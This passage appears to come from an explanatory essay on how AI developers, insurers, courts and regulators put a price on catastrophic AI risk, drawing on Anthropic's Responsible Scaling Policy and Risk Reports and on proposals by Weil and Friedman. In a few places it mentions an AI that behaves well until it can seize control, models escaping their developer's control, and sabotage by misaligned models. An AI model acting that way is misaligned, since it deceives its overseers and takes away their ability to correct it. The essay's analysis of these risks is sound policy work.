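It is hard to know whether the attackers would switch. They would have to know about the rival's model, be able to move to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two models together. Williams and colleagues think the last condition is unlikely to hold. The developer also has to judge the rival's safeguards from outside, when it has trouble measuring its own. Accidents are different, because a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice harms its own users whatever its rivals do. For loss of control, two models that each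 carry a 1% risk could together carry almost 2%.

Even with perfect information, every developer can argue that it adds little to the total risk. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *marginal risk is bs* imagines three developers that each have an 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone, and a 10% chance of making it safe if they do. The first such AI determines the outcome. The overall chance of disaster is 89.3%. With only two developers it would be 86.4%, so each of the three can truthfully say that it adds less than 3 percentage points. Their three contributions add up to less than 9 points, and no developer counts the other 80 or so.

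Courts have faced a similar problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner can say that its precautions would have made no difference. Some courts would still hold every owner liable, because otherwise all five could ignore the danger.

Risk can also build up over many releases. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* points out that developers are inconsistent about whether they compare a new model with a world without modern AI or with the most dangerous models already available. Under the second comparison, each of 50 successive releases could look harmless because it adds only a tenth of a percentage point to the risk, though together they would add 5 points.

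The added-risk argument is therefore reasonable for a single safeguard when rivals' behaviour really is fixed, but it is a bad rule for a whole industry because the least careful company sets the standard for the rest.

### When competition makes products safer

Competition can also push safety spending up. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Nikita Tsoy, October 2026) models one AI provider that serves several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use its AI as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency bears the cost.

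The agencies spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from the others. But competition also shrinks each agency's profits, which gives it less reason to invest in safety. The net effect depends on how similar the agencies' services are. With two agencies, safety spending falls as their services become more alike, until similarity reaches two-thirds on a scale from 0 to 1, and then rises.

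Adding more agencies lowers what each would spend on its own, so overall safety falls at first. It rises again once there are enough agencies, because the provider's spending benefits all of them and it can recover more of the cost in fees. The provider may still spend too little, since it has to bargain over those fees and keeps only part of the value of its safety work.

Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risk. The agencies in the model care about accidents because accidents cost them money, but most victims of an engineered pandemic would not have been customers of the company responsible. Competition may well improve the advice chatbots give without making anyone spend more on preventing pandemics.

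### What raises a developer's price

Customers pay for safety mainly when they benefit from it themselves. A safeguard worth $2 billion to the world is worth about 24 cents to the average person. Even a developer with a billion customers could charge them only about $240 million in total, and probably much less, because the safeguard would still protect them if they bought from someone else.

A good safety record can also help a developer attract staff and partners, as Williams and colleagues note, and protect its reputation if something goes wrong. If the company needs staff who care about strangers' lives, they can push its price on harm above what profit would justify. But developers partly share a reputation. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) warns that an "AI Three Mile Island" could devastate the whole sector, so a company that prevents one also protects its rivals.

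The owners and executives would also die in an extinction, but self-preservation strongly restrains only those who believe the risk is large and that holding back would reduce it. At a VSL of $10 million, avoiding a one-in-a-million chance of death is worth $10. An executive who values their own life a hundred times as highly would still give up only $1,000, which is very little compared with the fortune they could make. But even an ordinary person would give up more than a third of their consumption to eliminate a 10% chance of death.

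Insurance could make a developer pay for risk in advance, because a careful insurer charges more for a more dangerous system. Unlike the other incentives, it could also restrain a developer that honestly underestimates the danger. But little such insurance is available. The biggest AI companies would pay for billions of dollars of cover that doesn't exist, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, while the reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models only up to $50 million. Weil puts the largest insurance policies of any kind at around $10 billion. For the 1-in-10,000 disaster, an insurer covering the first $10 billion would expect to pay out $1 million, compared with society's expected loss of $2 billion, so even an accurate premium would barely change the developer's price on harm.

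Insurers are wary of covering AI partly because one fault could produce many claims at once. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said the industry could handle a single $400 million loss but not 1,000 or 10,000 claims from one AI provider's error, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that three providers have 80% of the market, but also that many applications keep a backup from another provider and developers fix flaws quickly. By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in American general liability policies, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. A small policy can still be useful, because the insurer often tests the model before covering it.

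### Weil's punitive damages

Weil proposes to charge developers for catastrophic risk before any catastrophe happens. When an AI system causes a lesser accident that could have gone much worse, the court would add punitive damages for the risk the developer took. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the formula for one victim's share:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

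N is the expected harm from disasters too large for anyone to compensate. CP is the harm this victim suffered, and CT is the total compensable harm the system was expected to cause. EP measures how closely the accident is related to the catastrophic risk. It is 1 if precautions that halve the victim's expected harm would also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they would lower that risk by only 10%. EA is the average of EP over all compensable harms.

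Suppose a system carries a 1-in-a-million risk of extinction, so N is $82 billion, and is expected to cause $100 million of ordinary harm. A victim who loses $1 million in an accident of average relevance receives $820 million in punitive damages on top of the $1 million. Across all victims, the developer expects to pay $82 billion in punitive damages, so its price on extinction matches society's. If it prevents some of the minor accidents but leaves the catastrophic risk unchanged, it still expects to pay the same punitive damages.

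American law doesn't currently allow this. Courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness. The Constitution also limits how far they can exceed the victim's own losses, and here they would be 820 times those losses.

Estimating N is harder than changing the law. Weil suggests testing whether a model could cause each kind of catastrophe and how likely it would be to do so, with rival experts arguing over the results in court. He thinks juries could be wrong in individual cases as long as they weren't biased on average, but nobody could check for that bias. If one expert put the risk of extinction at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in a billion, N would be either $82 trillion or $82 million. The economist Robin Hanson has instead proposed a fixed formula, which raises the damages for each item the accident matches on a checklist of warning signs. Weil considers this arbitrary and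 thinks applying it would take almost as much judgement.

Weil's suggestion that a court could use the harm the system has actually done as CT could also lead developers to pay too little. If a system had only a 10% chance of causing any lesser accident, the developer would pay N in one case out of ten and nothing in the others, so it would expect to pay only a tenth of what it should.

A developer could also game the rule by eliminating the accidents that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil accepts this danger in the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and replies that the formula should give heavy weight to how closely each accident is related to the catastrophic risk. That helps only while some accidents still happen, because a developer that prevented all of them would pay nothing, however dangerous its system was. A developer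 would also pay nothing if its AI behaved well until it could seize control, and such an AI is one of the systems people fear most.

Bankruptcy limits punitive damages too. If a company can pay at most $1 trillion at a time, charging it in full for a $20 trillion disaster requires at least 20 lesser accidents for every disaster, and charging it in full for extinction requires at least 82,000. A system with a 1-in-a-million chance of causing extinction would therefore need only an 8% chance of causing a lesser accident. But a system with a 1-in-1,000 chance would need to cause 82 lesser accidents, and the developer would presumably withdraw it long before that. The proposal therefore works best for small risks from systems that fail visibly, and is least effective for the most dangerous systems.

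In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) disagrees with other legal scholars who see lawsuits as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. In the AXRP interview, Weil adds that regulators need even more knowledge than juries, because they have to know both how large a risk is and what developers should do about it.

### Shared liability

In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, Friedman proposes that if a developer causes a catastrophe and can't pay for all the damage, the other leading developers should have to pay the rest. Suppose there are five developers, each worth $1 trillion, and one causes $20 trillion in damage. Under this rule, victims could collect $5 trillion instead of $1 trillion.

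The developer at fault still can't lose more than its own $1 trillion, so eliminating its risk is still worth $100 million to it, and it would refuse a $200 million safeguard. But the safeguard would now be worth another $400 million to its four rivals, who could help pay for it or press the developer to buy it. Friedman expects developers to monitor one another, share safety techniques and perhaps set up a joint insurance fund, as many large American law firms have done.

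Each developer's share of the bill would depend on how risky it was. Friedman suggests estimating this from figures such as the developer's compute and AI revenue. These figures mostly measure size, so a large, careful company could owe more than a small, reckless one.

Unlike Weil's proposal, shared liability doesn't require a court to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. But it would still leave $15 trillion of the damage unpaid, and it doesn't address disasters that no court would survive. Friedman designed it to work alongside other liability rules. If it also covered punitive damages, the most a court could collect after a lesser accident would rise from $1 trillion to $5 trillion, and collecting the full cost of a $20 trillion disaster would take 4 such accidents instead of 20.

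## What do AI safety frameworks and laws use in place of a price?

Laws and company policies on catastrophic AI risk rarely mention a price. Most describe dangerous abilities, list the safeguards a developer needs once a model has those abilities, and define which disasters count as catastrophic. The developer largely decides how much risk may remain and how much to spend on removing it. Some of these rules still imply a price, but calculating it requires probabilities that the rules don't include.

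### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risk, sets one for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons. It sets another for models that could help a well-funded team develop novel weapons by doing the work of one of the few hundred specialists it would otherwise have to recruit.

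A risk ceiling would instead limit the harm itself. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) give the example of a rule that a model must not add more than a certain number of percentage points to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of damage. They consider such limits more principled than capability thresholds but harder to check. They advise choosing a risk limit first, using it to decide where to set capability thresholds, and then relying mainly on those thresholds.

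The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also described in 2025 how hard it is to apply risk limits. A developer can test whether a model correctly answers questions about growing a virus. To turn the test result into the probability of an attack, it would have to estimate how many people want to carry one out, how many of them would use this model, how many would get past its filters, and how many would then succeed. If each of these four estimates could be wrong by a factor of three, the probability could be wrong by a factor of 81.

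A capability threshold can still imply a price at the point where safeguards become compulsory. Suppose a developer must adopt a $100 million package of safeguards once a model reaches a certain score on a biology test, and the package halves the risk from any model. If a model just below that score has an expected death toll of 20, the package would avert 10 deaths at $10 million each. The rule doesn't require the package for this model but does for a slightly more capable one, so whoever chose the score acted as though averting a death were worth about $10 million.

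That price falls when the safeguards get cheaper. If researchers cut the cost of the package to $5 million, much as Anthropic reduced the cost of its classifiers, the package could avert the same 10 deaths for $0.5 million each, and the rule still wouldn't require it. To keep its price constant, a developer would have to lower the threshold.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. It was not supposed to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. This worked like a ceiling on risk, though Anthropic never quantified the acceptable level.

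Version 3.0 dropped that commitment. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It concedes that this situation hasn't arisen yet. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, reports a second justification, that the old policy created perverse incentives. A company that has to buy expensive safeguards once it declares a threshold crossed has a good reason not to declare it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

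The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own. For the weapons threshold, its recommended standard for the industry is a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic doesn't put a number on "strong" or "significantly", and the standard doesn't mention cost, so the standard implies no price.

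Three further commitments depend on what competitors do. Under one, if Anthropic has clear evidence that it alone will soon have a model that can automate AI research, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It therefore commits to giving up at most that lead. At the earlier estimate of $560 million per month of delay to a model that raises sales by 10%, a three-month lead would be worth about $1.7 billion.

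If every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic promises to match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, and to delay until it can. The policy doesn't limit the cost of doing so, so the promise works like a risk ceiling set by other companies.

Only the last of the three commitments mentions cost. If a competitor adopts a safeguard significantly better than Anthropic's own, and Anthropic could adopt it at "comparable (or lower)" effort or cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match the result, though it won't necessarily delay a release to do so. In effect, the amount Anthropic will try to pay per death averted depends on what its competitors pay. Suppose a competitor pays $20 million for a filter that averts 5 expected deaths. If the filter would cost Anthropic the same, the company has promised to try to pay $4 million per death averted.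 If the filter cost each of them $500 million, Anthropic would have promised to try to pay $100 million per death. But the commitment doesn't cover a $1 million filter that averts 5 deaths if no competitor uses it.

The meaning of "comparable" is also unclear for companies of different sizes. If Anthropic had twice the competitor's traffic, the filter might cost it $40 million and avert 10 deaths, which is twice the competitor's total cost but the same cost per death averted.

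Anthropic revised its threshold definitions three times between April and July 2026. In July it specified that it wouldn't consider the threshold for automated AI research crossed if AI tools were greatly speeding up the work but overall progress was steady or slowing for other reasons. Each change may be justified, but Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects developers to rewrite any threshold that a seemingly harmless model crosses, and thinks they should sometimes accept the downsides of honouring it anyway.

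*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in November it had met the threshold for automated AI research, based on what it expected from future models. According to a document dated the day before, its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". For this threshold, Anthropic's own plan includes research into much stronger security, close monitoring of its AI development and reports on both. The plan doesn't include a pause, although the commitment to delay could apply if Anthropic had a clear lead. None of these measures depends on how many deaths it would avert, so meeting the threshold doesn't reveal a price.

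### The risk-benefit determination

The policy also requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must explain whether the company believes the benefits of its work justify the risks and, if so, why. This requirement is the closest the policy comes to cost-benefit reasoning.

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), the first under the new policy, addresses the question in two sentences. Anthropic considers the risks low and believes its work so far passes a "societal cost-benefit test" because it keeps the company in a position to do potentially beneficial things. Its examples include discounts of 70–75% for nonprofits, research tools that more than 10,000 scientists had used in the previous four weeks, and advice to policymakers. Anthropic warns that it may also be speeding up less careful developers, an effect it finds hard to analyse. The determination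 doesn't include a dollar value for the benefits or a probability for the risks.

The ratings behind it are also in words rather than numbers. Anthropic calls the risk of sabotage by its own models "very low but not negligible", and the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons low "but with substantial uncertainty". Anthropic (2026) nonetheless says on its web page about the policy that the Risk Reports "quantify risk". Someone might call both a 1-in-100 and a 1-in-a-million chance of killing everyone low, but the first is 10,000 times as large.

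Even if Anthropic's determination were fully quantified, it wouldn't show how much the company should pay for a safeguard. Suppose its work brings the world $100 billion in benefits and $10 billion in expected harm. The company passes the test because the benefits exceed the harm, and it would still pass if it refused a $1 million filter that would remove $1 billion of the harm. Passing is therefore consistent with any cutoff for spending per dollar of harm prevented, including zero.

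One passage in the February report comes closer to a price. At the time, Anthropic hadn't extended its strongest filters to every use that might help someone develop novel weapons. Doing so could hold back valuable life sciences research, and Anthropic wasn't sure that getting the risk very low would be worth the loss to society. It left the question open. If it had rejected the wider filters outright, and had estimated both the research they would hold back and the deaths they would avert, an outsider could have calculated an upper limit on the price it put on averting a death. By July, the policy called for similar filters on the most likely routes to such weapons once a model crosses the threshold.

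For each risk, Anthropic rates how much its systems add to the risk from other developers and how high the risk would be if every developer had similar models and practices. Under the policy, Anthropic may use the first rating to help justify going ahead when the risk from the whole industry is high. It must then explain how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. If this argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees, must approve the report.

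### Numbers in the August report

Anthropic's latest Risk Report, published on 14 August 2026, covers the period to 15 July. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the report's verdict as less favourable than February's. Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment, the danger that a model acts on harmful aims of its own, from "very low but not negligible" to "low". Because these ratings aren't numerical, they don't show whether the estimated risk rose by a tenth or tenfold, or how much more Anthropic should spend on reducing it.

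The report does contain a formula for this risk, Mowshowitz explains. For each kind of misalignment, Anthropic multiplies three things:

probability that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

The sum over all kinds is the expected harm, which a cost-benefit analysis needs. But Anthropic fills in the formula with words instead of numbers. In the section headings of its August *Risk Report* (2026), it calls severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed "very unlikely" and says the resulting harm is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". If "very unlikely" means 0.1% and "somewhat likely" means 80%, the expected harm is 0.02% of the possible harm. If they mean 1% and 55%, it is 0.45%, more than 20 times as much.

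It is easy to overestimate the share of harm that safeguards prevent, because they may not be running. The Next Web reports that Anthropic handled 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months without its bioweapon filters. A developer that assumed those filters covered all traffic would have overestimated how much harm they prevented per dollar spent.

Anthropic gives numerical estimates of the risk from novel biological and chemical weapons. According to Mowshowitz, it puts the chance that a given group tries to develop one at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1–10%, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon, deliberately or by accident, at 5–20% per decade. Multiplying these gives a risk of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. Anthropic's overall range is ten times higher, from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, so it seems to assume about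 ten such groups.

These figures allow a rough calculation of expected damage. Anthropic expects such a weapon to do at least ten times as much damage as Covid, which cost the United States $16 trillion by the earlier estimate. Damage of at least $160 trillion gives an expected loss of about $320 billion a year at the top of Anthropic's range and $0.8 billion at the bottom. A filter that removed 1% of the risk would therefore be worth between $8 million and $3.2 billion a year. The compute for Anthropic's newer classifiers costs roughly $48 million a year, as estimated earlier, so removing 1% of the risk would easily justify that cost at the top of the range but not at the bottom.

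The range describes the catastrophe as a whole, and the 1% is an assumption. To price a filter properly, Anthropic would need to estimate how much its models add to the risk and how much of that added risk the filter removes. Mowshowitz also thinks 1 in 50 per decade is too low, and points out that using the top of a range is a poor safeguard against misunderstanding the danger.

Webull reports that Anthropic again concluded that its work passes the societal cost-benefit test, but acknowledged that this could change as its systems become more capable. Mowshowitz sees both sides but doesn't think the company can judge the question objectively.

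Outside reviews have been limited so far. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, says in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic based its February rating for automated research mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, because most of the tests had become too easy for its models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, with access only to Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto their review, but it removed nothing and they didn't change their conclusions.

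### Which disasters count

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have frameworks similar to Anthropic's, and California and the European Union have rules that apply to all three companies. California's 2025 law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The EU's 2025 Code of Practice is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The table shows OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks as of 2025.

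| Rule | Harm that counts | Risk that may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Threats to human existence, or fundamental destabilisation of global systems | Whatever a "strong argument" supports |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Whatever remains after safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risk |
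| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | "Severe" harm, with no figure | An "acceptable" level |
| SB 53 | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident | No level given |
| EU Code of Practice | Large-scale harm from weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation or loss of control | A level the developer defines and justifies |

The figures in the middle column define which events count as catastrophic. They aren't prices, because they don't set a limit on how likely such an event can be, or what a developer should pay to make it less likely. SB 53 treats $1 billion of damage like 50 deaths, which works out to $20 million per death, but it also treats 50 serious injuries like 50 deaths, and nobody thinks an injury and a death are equally bad. OpenAI's definition would give a different amount, such as $100 million per death if "hundreds of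 billions" means $200 billion and "thousands" means 2,000.

SB 53 does set one sum that a developer might have to pay, a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. It applies to breaches such as failing to publish a framework or report a serious incident, and it doesn't grow with the number of people at risk. A developer that cared only about the penalty would pay at most $1 million to avoid each violation, whether 60 people or 60 million were at risk.

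A draft federal bill from Anthropic would go further with a similar definition by letting the government block models. It could do so only if a model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and a federal judge would have to order the suspension.

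The implied price of such an order would vary enormously with the number of people the attack would have killed. Suppose a suspension costs $1 billion and prevents an attack that had a 10% chance of happening. If the attack would have killed 60 people, the price is about $167 million per expected death averted. If it would have killed 60 million, the price is about $167. The definition covers both cases and doesn't establish whether a 10% chance is high enough to justify the order.

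The frameworks differ more in how they treat competitors. Anthropic promises to match a rival's better safeguards, which can make its own stricter. OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI says so publicly and judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

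Google DeepMind comes closest to the language of cost-benefit analysis, defining several of its thresholds by whether a model would cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". That could be a true risk ceiling, since expected harm is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability, but Google DeepMind doesn't say how much expected harm is severe. If it meant 1,000 expected deaths, a 1% chance of killing 100,000 people would reach the threshold and a 0.1% chance would not.

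Under the EU Code, a developer must define levels of risk for each type of catastrophe, justify the levels it accepts, leave a margin for error and go ahead only if the risk is within the accepted levels. It must describe the levels in terms of a model's capabilities and may add estimates of risk. The Code therefore allows a numerical limit on risk but doesn't require one, and it implies a price only once a developer has set the levels.

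### Ceilings with numbers

Regulators already set numerical limits on the risk from aircraft and nuclear reactors, and the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has proposed a monthly limit for AI. A monthly limit can look stricter than it is because the risk accumulates. A 0.1% chance of extinction each month, for example, would add up to about 1.2% after a year and 5.8% after five years. If the limit applied to each developer separately, three developers that all used their full allowance would together create a risk of about 16% over five years.

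A ceiling on total risk can conflict with a deadline. A government might want advanced AI by a certain date because it fears a hostile country will build it first, or because it hopes AI will cure diseases that are killing people now. The first row of this table is the race in Gan's model of three competing developers, and the last row is the common pace in the same model. The other rows assume the total hazard falls by the same percentage with each extra month.

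| Time taken | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 18 months | 75% |
| 36 months | 37% |
| 48 months | 20% |
| 60 months | 10% |
| 69 months | 6% |

On these figures, developers could meet a 10% risk ceiling with a five-year deadline but not with a four-year one, unless better safety research roughly halved the risk at four years. Without that improvement, the government would have to choose whether to break the ceiling or the deadline. If it kept the deadline, the ceiling would do little to limit the risk.

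The price a ceiling implies depends on the cost of the last step toward it. Suppose each month of delay costs the world $1 trillion and a catastrophe would kill everyone. Extending the delay from 18 months to 69 would cost $51 trillion and avert about 5.7 billion expected deaths, or $9,000 each on average. The 69th month alone would avert about 30 million, at roughly $33,000 each. Both prices are far below an American VSL, so in this example a government using ordinary cost-benefit reasoning would want a ceiling below 6%. If the true risk were a thousand times smaller at every point, the last month would cost more than $30 million per death averted, and the same government would end the delay sooner.

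Shlegeris doubts legal ceilings because he thinks regulators would find the real level of risk insane. Expected deaths make this doubt easier to understand. A regulator that allowed a 0.1% chance of extinction each month would be approving 8.2 million expected deaths a month. A limit of 1 in a million a year would still allow 8,200 expected deaths a year, and no developer could currently prove that it met that limit. The regulator would then have to keep advanced models off the market, whatever the consequences, or accept a risk assessment it had good reason to disbelieve.

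## How could a developer set an explicit price?

A developer that wanted to choose its price deliberately could follow six steps:

1. Choose a unit of harm, such as deaths.
2. Set a cutoff for that unit.
3. Estimate how much harm each proposed measure would avert, with a range around each estimate.
4. Rank the measures by cost per expected harm averted.
5. Fund the measures below the cutoff.
6. Compare the remaining risk with a separate risk ceiling, and buy more safety or withhold the model if the risk is too high.

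Ranking and funding are simple arithmetic once the developer has the other figures. Most of the difficulty is in the estimates, which for AI catastrophes can easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

### Deaths, dollars or percentage points

Deaths are a natural unit of harm for pandemics, and the developer can compare the cost of averting a death directly with a VSL. But most cyberattacks kill nobody. A developer that counted only deaths would assign no value to a filter that prevents $1 billion of damage from ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) measure the harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks in dollars for simplicity, but note that attacks on infrastructure can also kill.

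A developer can measure both deaths and property damage in dollars once it has put a price on a death. But the total then mixes a prediction with a value judgement. If the board halves its value of a life, the estimated harm from pandemic deaths also halves, though the danger hasn't changed. A developer can avoid this by recording deaths and property damage separately and converting deaths to dollars only at the end.

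The third option is to measure a safeguard by how many percentage points it takes off the probability of a global catastrophe. A developer can then compare two ways to prevent the same catastrophe without first deciding how bad it would be or what future generations are worth. But this measure leaves out smaller disasters. A safeguard against an epidemic that would kill a million people would score zero unless the epidemic might also end civilisation. The developer also still needs a price per percentage point to know when to stop spending on safeguards.

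### The price of a hundredth of a percentage point

Philanthropists have argued for years about how much to pay for a reduction in existential risk, usually one of 0.01 percentage points. Existential risk is the risk of extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (NunoSempere, 2026) collects several answers. The last column of the table converts them into a price per death, assuming that the catastrophe would kill all 8.2 billion people.

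| Basis of the price | Price per 0.01 points | Price per expected death averted |
|---|---|---|
| A forum user's gut feeling about available grants | $100 million to $1 billion | $120 to $1,200 |
| Another user's estimate, from the value of saving people now alive | $3.5 billion | $4,300 |
| An estimate by the foundation Open Philanthropy | $20 billion | $24,000 |
| NunoSempere's own earlier answer | Over $70 billion | Over $85,000 |
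| A VSL of $10 million, for comparison | $8.2 trillion | $10 million |

The philanthropic prices differ by a factor of at least 700, partly because people were answering different questions. Some asked how much it is worth to prevent the catastrophe, and others asked how cheap prevention has to be to compete with the best health charities. A donor with limited money has to ask instead how cheaply anyone can buy a reduction in risk. For example, NunoSempere once valued a good pair of headphones at $6,000 or more, but it would be foolish to pay that when excellent ones cost less than $500.

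NunoSempere suggests that donors should eagerly fund anything that costs less than about $5.4 million per 0.01 percentage points of existential risk removed, and reject anything that costs more than about $3 billion for the same reduction. The lower figure is the total money available for reducing existential risk ($3–15 billion) divided by the total risk (7–30%). The higher figure assumes a project that employs 10–100 million people for 5–50 years and eliminates a catastrophe that was otherwise certain. A year of Anthropic's safety compute, estimated earlier at $0.8 billion, would have to lower the risk by about 1.5 percentage points to meet the lower threshold, but only by about 0.0027 percentage points to avoid rejection under the higher one.

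A developer shouldn't simply adopt a philanthropic price as its cutoff, because it is creating the danger itself, whereas donors choose among dangers that other people created. A factory owner can't reasonably refuse a $1 million repair that would save a neighbour's life because a charity could save 200 lives with the money. The value of a statistical life, about $10 million, is therefore a better starting point. A developer with a fixed budget may run out of money before it has funded every safety measure below that price, however, and its effective cutoff will then be lower.

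### From test scores to probabilities

To estimate what a safeguard achieves, a developer has to estimate real-world harm from a model's test results. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a general method. The analyst chooses a few representative scenarios, splits each into parts such as the number of attackers and their chance of success, and estimates the risk without AI. Experts then judge how much each part would change if a model reached a given test score. A computer draws a value for each part from the experts' ranges, combines the values, and repeats this thousands of times to get a range for the total risk.

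*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) applies a similar approach to epidemics started by lone attackers or very small groups. The model multiplies estimates of how many people could make a dangerous virus, how many would try in a given year, how often they would escape detection, how often an attack would become an epidemic, and how many people it would kill. Righetti based the estimates on past cases, comparable events in other fields, a forecasting survey and interviews with experts.

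The main scenario supposes that AI enables another 10% of people with a science or engineering degree to make a virus as complex as influenza, that it helps them plan an attack, and that nobody has added new safeguards.

| Estimate | Without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| People able to make such a virus and carry out an attack | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.87 million) |
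| Chance of an epidemic each year | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Expected deaths each year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |

The brackets give 90% ranges. With AI help, the top of the range for deaths is about 250 times the bottom. Six experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the model and estimated 8,000 expected deaths with AI help, with a range of 550 to 250,000.

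Even with a range that wide, some decisions are clear. Suppose a safeguard removes 1% of the risk in the AI scenario. It averts 140 expected deaths a year on the middle estimate, 12 at the bottom of the range and 3,050 at the top. At a cutoff of $10 million per expected death averted, it is worth $1.4 billion, $120 million or $30.5 billion a year. Anthropic's newer classifiers cost about $48 million a year in compute by the earlier estimate, so a safeguard at that price would be worth its cost throughout the range. At the older version's price of about $1.1 billion, it would be worth its cost on the middle estimate but not at the bottom. This risk comes from every developer's models together, though, and one company's safeguard might remove much less than 1% of it.

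Experts have also estimated the effect of safeguards directly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. With the same AI capability, it fell to 0.4% if developers protected their models against misuse and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. That 0.85-point reduction would avert at least 850 expected deaths a year, worth $8.5 billion at $10 million per death. A developer can't credit all of that to its own safeguards, because the estimate also includes the effect of DNA screening.

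*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that cyber experts can draw on decades of breach reports, while biosecurity experts have to reason about attacks that haven't happened. Cyberattacks should therefore be easier to model, but Murray, Quarks and colleagues still had great difficulty. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to estimate the effect of AI on ransomware attacks against small companies. Each expert had to make 50 estimates, discuss them with the others and then revise them. The results had such a long upper tail that the average risk was higher than at least three quarters of the simulated outcomes.

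For their other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues had a language model play various experts. In the ransomware scenario, its estimates were lower than those of the human experts, sometimes by more than a factor of ten for the total increase in risk. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet. Their risk models may still help a developer see which assumption matters most and where its experts disagree.

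### Averages, caution and disproportion

Expected harm is an average, so the developer should use the average of its range rather than the median. Righetti's figure of 14,000 deaths is the median of the simulated results. The average must be at least about 22,000, because the 5% of results above 305,000 alone add more than 15,000 to it.

To rank safety measures, the developer also has to average the risk reduction per dollar rather than the cost per point of reduction, because it pays the same whether a measure succeeds or fails. NunoSempere simulated the cost of lowering existential risk through technical AI safety research. The median cost was $27 million per 0.01 points, but the average was $94 billion, presumably because the research achieved almost nothing in a few simulations, which made the cost per point enormous. Averaging the risk reduction per dollar instead gives a cost of about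 $7.4 million per 0.01 points.

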